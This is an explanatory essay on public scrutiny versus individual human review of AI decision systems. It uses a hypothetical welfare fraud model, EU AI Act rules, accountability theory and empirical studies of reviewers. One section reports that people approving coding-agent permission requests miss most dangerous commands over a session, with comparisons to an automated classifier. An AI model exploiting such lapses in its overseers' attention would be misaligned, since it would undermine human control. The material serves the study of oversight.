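# Public Scrutiny as a Complement to Individual Human Oversight of AI Systems

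## Case-by-case human review and public scrutiny defined

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a diagnosis or a job interview. These systems make mistakes, so many laws and company policies have a person check, approve or override individual outputs before they affect anyone. Lawyers and engineers usually mean this by "human oversight", but "case review" is a more exact name.

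In public scrutiny, people outside the organisation that runs an AI system examine the system and the decision to use it, on the public's behalf and at least partly in the open. Journalists, researchers, claimants' groups, citizens' panels, courts, parliaments and official watchdogs all do this. A case reviewer asks whether the system was right about a particular person, whereas outside critics can ask how often it is wrong, about whom, and whether the organisation should be using it at all.

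### A caseworker and a fraud model

A hypothetical welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month and has the staff to look closely at a few hundred. It buys a model from a software company. In EU law, the company is the provider because it develops and supplies the system, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The claimants are the affected people, although they never use the software themselves.

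The model compares each new claim with past ones and scores it higher the more it resembles those found to be fraudulent. The software flags claims that score above a threshold somebody has set. Suppose it flags 500 in a given month. A caseworker opens each file, reads the documents, perhaps phones the claimant, and then sends the claim to the fraud investigators or releases the payment. The other 9,500 claims go through without anyone checking them for fraud.

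*Essential Services*, a European Commission guide to which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), includes a nearly identical example. A system flags applications that show signs of irregularity or fraud, and a case handler then takes over. The Commission classes the system as high-risk even though a human makes the finding, because the flag determines whether a claim faces further investigation, delay, suspension or possible refusal. A claimant whose rent money arrives three weeks late is harmed by the delay, whatever the caseworker decides.

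Writers on such arrangements often say that a human is "in" or "on" the loop. As Laux (2023) explains in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, a person in the loop takes part in every decision the system makes, while a person on the loop monitors its overall operation. The caseworker is in the loop for the 500 flagged claims. If the software instead suspended payments by itself, while a supervisor watched the daily totals and could halt it, the supervisor would be on the loop. Both work for the agency and deal with a system that is already running.

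The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Oversight can also take place before a system goes into use, but the EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight procedures where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter ones where it is low.

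In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derive four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective. The first is causal power, which a caseworker reviewing flagged claims has if clearing a flag releases the payment. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the claim and the model to tell a bad flag from a good one. The third is self-control, which means being free to act and alert enough to do so even after dozens of files. The fourth is fitting intentions, such as wanting to spare an honest claimant a wrongful investigation rather than wanting to clear the backlog. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that research on how well real reviewers perform has produced mixed results.

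### What EU law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the product or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

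Article 14 then lists what the provider must enable the reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. At the welfare agency, the caseworker must be able to understand what the fraud model can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking. The caseworker must also be able to interpret the score correctly, disregard or reverse a flag, and stop the system with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in police, border and asylum work where the law considers this disproportionate.

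As the deployer, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For welfare systems, deployer duties under Article 26 apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point to an asymmetry between provider and deployer, in that the Act obliges the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. Yet in the welfare example the agency decides how many files a caseworker must finish in a day, and that number may matter more than any on-screen warning.

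Article 14 does apply more broadly than the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject, without their consent, to decisions made solely by automated means. Laux recounts the criticism that an organisation could escape the older rule by adding a person who approves everything. Article 14 applies whatever the degree of human involvement, so it covers a fraud model that only makes recommendations. Laux, writing about the drafts of 2021 to 2023, complained that they required effective oversight without much guidance on how to achieve it. The complaint still applies to the text in force, which sets no minimum time per file and does not require the agency to test whether its caseworkers catch the model's errors.

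Article 14 also concerns only the people whom the agency appoints, and gives no role to claimants, reporters or members of parliament. The duty to monitor for anomalies takes reviewers somewhat beyond the single file, but they remain insiders looking at a system that management has already chosen. Other chapters of the Act provide for public scrutiny through an EU database of high-risk systems and market surveillance by public authorities.

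### Beyond first-degree and second-degree oversight

Laux sorts overseers in a way that is more useful here than the loop. First-degree overseers have what he calls counterfactual influence, meaning that the system's initial decision could have come out differently because of them. The caseworker is one, and so is a doctor who weighs a diagnostic suggestion or a judge who reads a risk score before ruling. Second-degree overseers act after the initial decision, through reviews, audits and appeals, so they can correct an outcome but cannot shape the initial decision.

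The person who set the fraud model's threshold is harder to classify. Lowering it slightly would send 800 claims a month to the caseworkers instead of 500. Whoever sets it therefore has counterfactual influence over hundreds of people at once, but nobody would describe choosing the number as reviewing a case. Laux would decide case by case whether to count developers as first-degree overseers. The difficulty of classifying them shows how much of a decision can be made before any reviewer sees the case.

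Public scrutiny overlaps with second-degree oversight but differs from it. An auditor employed by the agency who samples fifty old files and reports to the director is a second-degree overseer, but the public learns nothing from the audit. A tribunal that restores one claimant's payment also corrects an outcome, often in open court, but may never mention the model. Public scrutiny starts when outsiders examine the system itself, including its data, its threshold, its errors across all 10,000 claims, and the agency's reasons for buying it. It can also take place when there is no output to change or correct, as when a city council debates a proposed purchase.

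The EDPS devotes nearly all of its paper to improving the work of individual operators, but ends by recommending institutional review as well, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. It argues that human oversight cannot fully cure flaws inherent in a system, and that relying on operators alone risks lending legitimacy to a defective one. Caseworkers would still be needed for work a parliament won't take on, such as phoning 500 claimants a month.

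### Accountability and the four working parts

A definition of public scrutiny has to include what happens to the organisation under examination, because scrutiny that changes nothing is only commentary. This is usually called accountability, a word people often use simply as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens separates that sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold an organisation to account. This section uses the second sense because an observer can establish whether such a mechanism exists.

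An earlier article, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes the mechanism as a relationship between an actor, which may be an official or an organisation, and an accountability forum, a body or public to which the actor must explain itself. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and justifies it. The forum can then question the actor about the facts and the legitimacy of what it did. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

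Two requirements of this account exclude much of what is called accountability. First, the actor must have a formal or informal obligation to answer to a particular forum. Transparency alone therefore does not qualify. If the agency publishes a page about its fraud model but no one has the standing to ask questions about it, Bovens would say the agency has met only a precondition of accountability. Second, consequences must be possible, though they need not follow. Scholars disagree on this point, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens sides with those who insist on sanctions but prefers the broader word "consequences", because an ombudsman (an official who investigates citizens' complaints) often cannot punish but can still obtain redress.

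Applied to an AI system, the three steps leave a gap. Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, and an official who misspent money generally knows it. The welfare agency may have no idea that its model flags single parents twice as often as other claimants who are equally honest. It can answer every question truthfully and the fault will stay hidden. Such a fault is a systematic error, one that recurs across many cases because of the system's design, data or rules, and somebody has to go and find it. That work deserves a place of its own, which gives public scrutiny four working parts:

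- **Disclosure.** The agency makes known that it uses a fraud model, what the model does and what information it draws on.
- **Detection.** Someone finds the pattern in the flags, by testing the model, analysing its results or collecting claimants' experiences.
- **Judgment.** A forum decides whether the pattern is acceptable, and whether the agency should be using the model at all.
- **Consequence.** The agency changes the model, repays people, abandons the system or suffers some penalty for refusing.

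Public scrutiny can begin before an agency discloses anything. Claimants who compare their letters may detect a pattern in a system the agency never announced, and the agency then discloses it under pressure. Some scrutiny can also take place before any harm occurs. Bovens treats accountability as looking backwards and distinguishes it from consultation, in which people contribute to a policy before it is adopted. But he also describes ministers who must justify their positions to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate, and he counts a veto among the possible consequences. A council that makes the agency defend its plan, and can reject it, is close enough to that example to count as public scrutiny.

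So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to say who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The fraud model has a provider, a buyer, somebody who set the threshold, a minister who wanted savings, and a caseworker whose name is on the letter. Case review draws attention to the caseworker. A forum can avoid the difficulty by treating the organisation as a single actor, as Bovens says courts and administrative watchdogs often do.

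### Who scrutinises, and with what powers

Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. The table adapts his list to AI systems and leaves out professional bodies, which mainly judge individual practitioners. The forums' powers differ by country, so the entries describe what is typical.

| Who scrutinises | What they can usually see | What they can usually compel |
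|---|---|---|
| Affected people and their associations | Their own letters and files, and each other's if they compare | A fresh look at their own case, through complaint or appeal |
| Journalists and researchers | Published records, replies to information requests, leaks, their own test results | Nothing directly |
| Citizens' panels | What the agency and invited experts show them | Seldom more than a public reply |
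| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or that the court orders them to produce | Annulment of a decision, compensation, an end to an unlawful practice |
| Legislatures | Ministers' reports, testimony, documents they demand | Answers, changes in law or budget, sometimes a resignation |
| Ombudsmen and audit offices | The agency's internal files and staff | Cooperation with the inquiry, but rarely the remedy |
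| Regulators | Records and technical documents within their remit | Corrections and fines, where the law provides for them |

These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court may find the fraud model lawful while an audit office finds it a waste of money. The forums also depend on one another, since few can both find a fault and correct it. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament can put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the head of the agency.

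## What a person reviewing individual cases can and cannot catch

Lawmakers have mostly relied on caseworkers for oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on such oversight, and compares what reviewers are expected to do with what experiments and field studies have found them doing.

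### Three kinds of policy and two flaws

Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, much as the General Data Protection Regulation does. Green finds this approach the weakest. In criminal justice and child protection, an official usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes nothing. Elsewhere, an agency can technically comply by adding someone who approves everything. Many of these laws also let people request human review of an automated decision that went against them, but this helps only those who know they can ask, and the harm may already have happened by the time they do.

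Another fourteen documents stress that the algorithm only advises, while an official decides and has discretion to override it. Green objects that people are bad at judging when to override. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain defendants the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

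The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" review. The reviewer must understand how the algorithm works, weigh all the other relevant information, and have the authority to disagree. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely. EDPS (2025) has since defined it as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. Green doubts that many reviewers would meet this standard. In experiments he cites, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use the algorithm better, and sometimes led them to trust it more when it was wrong.

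Green concludes that reviewers cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame for its errors onto frontline staff. The Austrian Public Employment Service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. When critics raised its limitations, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" for a human to review. If a case goes wrong, the people who chose the system can blame the person who handled it. Detroit's police chief did this when he blamed sloppy investigation for a wrongful arrest that followed a false face match.

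Green supports this charge with examples rather than measurements. It would be hard to show how many agencies would have dropped a system if they couldn't have promised human review. But the incentive he describes is real, and it exists even when reviewers are good at their job, because the agency's leaders still have someone else to blame.

Some regulators try to catch sham review by checking how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine. Under British and EU data protection guidance, a process may count as solely automated if the human almost always agrees. Green thinks this is backwards, because an agency should repair or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, and win approval for it, before they adopt it.

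### Loomis and the limits of judicial discretion

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, is Green's main example of a court relying on judges' discretion to justify using a doubtful tool. The tool, COMPAS, is a commercial risk assessment that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within the next two years. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they exercised their own judgement, and required a list of known concerns to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without COMPAS.

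Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it is not allowed to change any, there is no reason to show it to the judge. He adds that the court gave judges conflicting advice by praising risk assessments as reliable while warning that they may contain errors and biases.

The court's position is a little more defensible than Green suggests, because a judge can give a score some weight among other factors, as with a character reference, without letting it settle the sentence. Green has a stronger case against the court's confidence that anyone can tell afterwards whether the score mattered. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People tend not to notice such shifts in their own reasoning, so a judge could sincerely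 but wrongly report that the score made no difference.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination, whereas most earlier experiments had tested whether an algorithm makes people's decisions more accurate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units, which grew to 300, and could choose how much to return.

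The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well at the sums or repay the most. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models used all of these except gender and nationality.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI's advice might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that it would not.

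The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, though not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had registered a prediction in advance that people would follow the fair AI more.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, also compares how the chosen applicants performed with how the AI's preferred applicants would have performed.

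| Condition | Lending: average repaid by chosen applicants | Lending: average if the professional had followed the AI | Hiring: average sums by chosen applicants | Hiring: average if the professional had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

On their own, the professionals did no better than someone picking applicants at random, and AI advice did not improve their results.

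The AI changed whom participants chose. Without it, they leaned slightly towards women. By the report's estimates, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man who was otherwise identical. The fair AI removed that lean. The generic AI, which graded men higher, turned it into a bias against women, most clearly among male professionals, and also made Italian applicants less likely to be chosen. German professionals still favoured German applicants when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality.

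Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals did not rubber-stamp the advice, but discriminatory advice still influenced them because they discounted good and bad advice by about the same amount.

The generic AI's advice was worth more money, so a professional who noticed the discrimination had a reason to tolerate it. The experiment therefore can't distinguish reviewers who missed the discrimination from those who tolerated it. Real employers may create the same temptation, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

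The participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the fair and generic AIs as equally fair, even though they had been told which one they were using, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. This poses a difficulty for a law like the AI Act, which is meant to keep reviewers aware of their own automation bias.

### Overrides at a child welfare hotline

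The best evidence in favour of case review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where workers on a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records. The score reflected how likely the child was to be the subject of another call or to be placed outside the home. If the placement score reached 18, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

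Some time after the launch, the county discovered a technical fault that had put wrong values, often zeros, into some calculations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault, which would have been unethical to introduce on purpose, to compare the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced.

The workers caught many of the errors. They sent investigators in 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but in only 57% of those labeled by mistake. The difference was larger where the software had understated the risk. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the understated calls and around 30% of the rest. The home visits supported their decisions. The agency accepted more than half of the investigated families in the understated group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

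These results are limited because most of the errors were small and the main measure was the model's own corrected score, not what was happening in the child's home. Workers also showed no comparable ability to correct overstated risk below the highest band of scores. And 57% is well above the share of all calls that workers sent for investigation, about 45%, so the mistaken label may have led to investigations of some families who would otherwise have been left alone.

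These reviewers did so much better than the professionals in the European experiment because they had information of their own. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the correct values were still available. The professionals saw only the characteristics that went into the generic AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the call workers had learned the job before the tool was introduced, and ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

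Yet the workers apparently did not discover the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They could tell that a particular family's score looked wrong without knowing that the software was miscalculating scores across the county.

### Approval fatigue and skill loss among people supervising AI agents

Programmers who work with AI agents now do a version of case review, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. These agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, editing files and running commands, and they ask permission before steps that might do damage. After many such requests, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue."

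Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure that the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported. The figure had reached 97% by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in August 2026. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

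Anthropic published its comparison while making the classifier the default on most of its subscription plans, so it had a product to promote. But the decline within a session fits the accounts of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners did, but also interrupted them more often.

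An agent's requests for approval can make proper review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

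Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage outlasts the session. They draw on Bainbridge (1983), who described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less ready when it fails. A programmer who has stopped writing code may lose the knowledge needed to see what is wrong with an agent's code. Their evidence comes from research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI users in general, and developers' own accounts. So it is reasonable to expect skill loss in people who supervise agents, but unlike approval fatigue, it has not been quantified. Skill loss is relevant to Allegheny, where the successful reviewers had learned to judge calls without a score.

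### How far training and better design help

Green accepts that preparing reviewers better and giving them better tools would probably help somewhat. The most promising technique he mentions is to have reviewers commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's answer. This works against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and has improved results in experiments. It also takes time, and agencies often buy the software to save time.

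Training reduces automation bias less than its popularity suggests. Green cites research in which training lessened the bias but did not eliminate it, even when people had explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

Better interfaces have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants who checked the work of an agent that browses the web. In the first, ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants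 found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful in a study of that size. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because a clearer display can make a wrong answer more convincing.

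Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures, including deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating reviewers before they tire, and exercises to maintain their skills. These proposals are sensible and have support from neighbouring fields, but they don't remove a difficulty that Green takes from Bainbridge. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. The Allegheny case suggests that this can work when the reviewer has information the model lacks. An agency that wants useful case review should therefore give its caseworkers the original documents and the time to phone the claimant, which will probably help more than another hour of training on automation bias.

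### The size of sample needed to see a pattern

Suppose the welfare agency follows all this advice and ends up with a caseworker who is never wrong about a claim. The fraud model wrongly flags some honest people in each of two groups, say single parents and everyone else. Among the flagged claims she reviews, 10% are wrongly flagged in one group and 15% in the other, and she clears all of the wrongly flagged claims. Would she notice that a larger share of the flags is wrong in one group?

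A statistician would ask how many cases she needs before she can tell the gap from chance. Two conventions set the standard. A significance level of 5% means that, if no gap existed, the test would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that, if the gap is real, the test will find it four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of cases in each is:

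n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.10 and 0.15, and p̄ is their average, 0.125. 1.96 and 0.842 are the bell curve values for the chosen significance and power. The numerator is about 1.714 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives 686 cases per group.

If the caseworker reviews 100 cases from each group a year, she needs almost seven years to reach 686 from each. After one year she would expect 10 wrongful flags in one group and 15 in the other, but these counts vary so much by chance that in roughly one year in six she would see no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. A formal test on a single year's files would have about a 19% chance of detecting the difference. An agency that handles 20,000 such cases a year, split evenly between the two groups, reaches 686 from each in about 25 days.

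Larger gaps are easier to detect. If the rates were 10% and 40%, she would need only 32 cases per group, or about four months' work, and might well become suspicious sooner. Smaller gaps would take her too long to detect. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 cases per group, which is 25 years' work for her and three months' for the agency. In a large system, a gap of that size can still mean hundreds of wrongful investigations a year.

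Her position is even worse than this calculation suggests, because she sees only claims that the model has flagged. If it flags honest single parents twice as often as other honest claimants, she may notice many single parents in her pile, but she can't tell whether the number is disproportionate without knowing who made the thousands of claims that passed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from longer-term monitoring of combined data, and gives fairness between groups as an example of what the longer-term work is for. Somebody has to combine the caseworkers' files, record which group each claimant belongs to, and compare the groups.

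### Unknown outcomes and questions outside the job

The arithmetic also depends on the caseworker knowing which flags were wrongful, and often she won't. If she sends a claim to the fraud investigators, another team finishes the case and may never tell her the result. If she releases the payment, probably nobody will check whether the claimant was honest. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback on their own performance or the AI's, they could not judge how their decisions had turned out.

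An agency can supply some of that feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Reviewers would probably learn from such data, but the agency would also have to follow up a sample of cleared and unflagged claims, because its ordinary records contain no investigation results for them.

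A caseworker can clear a flag and report that the model seems unfair, and under the AI Act she should be able to halt the model. But even with more information, her job of reviewing individual files would not include deciding whether the agency should score claimants for fraud at all, or spend the money on helping them fill in the forms instead.

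## Why the check should be public

The welfare agency could hire its own statisticians to combine the caseworkers' files, or the government could create a regulator that inspects every fraud model in the country and keeps its findings confidential. Either would see patterns that a caseworker with 200 files a year can't. The case for public scrutiny therefore depends on what openness adds beyond expertise and independence.

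Philosophers and writers on AI have offered four main reasons for openness. The first is that people should have a say over rules that bind them. The second is that they know things about a system's effects that experts don't. The third is that officials look harder for faults when others may find them first. The fourth is that nobody should have to live under a power they cannot challenge. Each reason faces a serious objection, and they don't all support the same degree of openness.

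### Legitimacy and the choice of threshold

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and the agency can choose between two thresholds. All the counts below are invented.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 150 | 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 350 | 600 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 150 | 100 |

The lower threshold catches 50 more fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 250 more honest people, five for each extra fraud caught. Let w be the number of wrongful flags that are as bad as one missed fraud. The total harm is then 150w + 350 under the higher threshold and 100w + 600 under the lower one, so the lower threshold is better only if w is greater than 5. A good statistician can estimate every number in the table, but she can't determine w from her training because it depends on how to weigh public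 money against an honest family's late rent.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) separates administrative errors, such as bad calibration or badly chosen data, from political errors, where officials fail to define and authorise a trade-off between values. A wrong w is a political error. No caseworker can correct it file by file, and the model may be working exactly as its designers intended.

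Specialists often make such choices among themselves. In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses sociologist Ulrich Beck's word "subpolitics" for decisions that data scientists, standards bodies and professional campaigners make by their own methods. He argues that the people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it, and should also decide whether a field such as child protection uses AI at all. They need not agree. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), the aim is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even when they dislike the result.

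Electing the minister who runs the agency gives the public little say over a threshold inside a piece of purchased software. Few voters will hear of the threshold, and they can't reward or punish a choice they have never heard of.

People disagree about such trade-offs. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between a public servant and an AI program that decided benefit claims faster but wrongly rejected more of them. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons accepted 5. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different waiting times and error rates. In both countries, current claimants were less willing than everyone else to leave the decision to the AI,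 by just under 6 points on a 100-point scale.

A third study, in which Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, helps explain the gap. Claimants gave wrongful rejections nearly the same weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. Speed is the benefit agencies most often advertise to claimants. In the British study, Dong and colleagues also told some participants that a person could appeal against an unfair rejection. The participants believed this, but it made no detectable difference to what they would accept. A promise of individual review may therefore do little to settle a dispute about the rule itself.

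These results also support an objection. Claimants made up only a fifth of the representative American sample. If everyone voted on the threshold, people whom the model will never score would decide it, and they might choose a w of 10 because others would bear the consequences. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, similarly draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that when a threat falls mainly on a marginalised group, the majority may not recognise it as a threat. They doubt that a more sophisticated voting system would help. Quadratic voting, for example, lets people put more weight on the questions they care about most, but it does not restrain a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment.

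The objection is a sound argument against setting thresholds by referendum. It is a much weaker argument against making them public, because most of the officials who would otherwise choose them in private are not claimants either. If the threshold is secret, the minority is still outnumbered and also can't object. The minority needs legal rights that a majority can't vote away and a way to challenge the rule without winning a vote.

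### What claimants know that experts don't

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. He was replying to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had little faith in the public. According to Standard Ebooks' *The Public and Its Problems*, by 1927, when his book appeared, Dewey agreed with Lippmann that the public was confused and easy to manipulate, and that nobody could digest all the relevant information. Lippmann therefore preferred government by a technically skilled elite. Dewey replied that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and so no longer have the knowledge that matters.

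Elizabeth Anderson develops this into an account of how democracies learn. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), she compares Dewey's view with two mathematical models of group intelligence and prefers Dewey's because it has room for people with different experiences, for discussion as well as voting, and for feedback such as elections and protests. She uses community forestry groups in South Asia as a case study. The groups were local and knew the forest well, but they managed it less intelligently than they could have because they kept women from taking part, and some of those women had knowledge the groups needed. A welfare agency that consults "the community" but not the people who claim benefits could miss needed knowledge in the same way.

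Well-meaning people can still misjudge what those affected by an AI system would accept. Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to predict how claimants would answer, and they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. The British participants could earn money for accurate predictions. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a current claimant, or expected to claim soon did not do detectably better. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

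The asymmetry is only partial. American claimants also misjudged non-claimants, by 4.8 points, and in the third study they again misjudged how much non-claimants minded wrongful rejections. The gaps are also fairly small, and they concern opinions rather than harms. They give officials reason to doubt that they know what claimants would accept, but they do not show that claimants are better at spotting a faulty model.

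### The Condorcet jury theorem

One of the models that Anderson rejects is the best-known mathematical argument for trusting large groups. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number n of judges who decide by majority. Each judge is right with probability p, and each judge's success is independent of the others'. The probability that the majority is right is:

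P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 75.3% of the time. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

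The theorem depends heavily on its two assumptions. In the middle column below, the judges share their evidence. The evidence is sound in four cases out of five, and in those cases each judge is right 70% of the time. In the rest it misleads all of them, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). In the last column, the judges are independent but each is right only 40% of the time.

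| Number of judges | 60% right, independent | 60% right, shared evidence | 40% right, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
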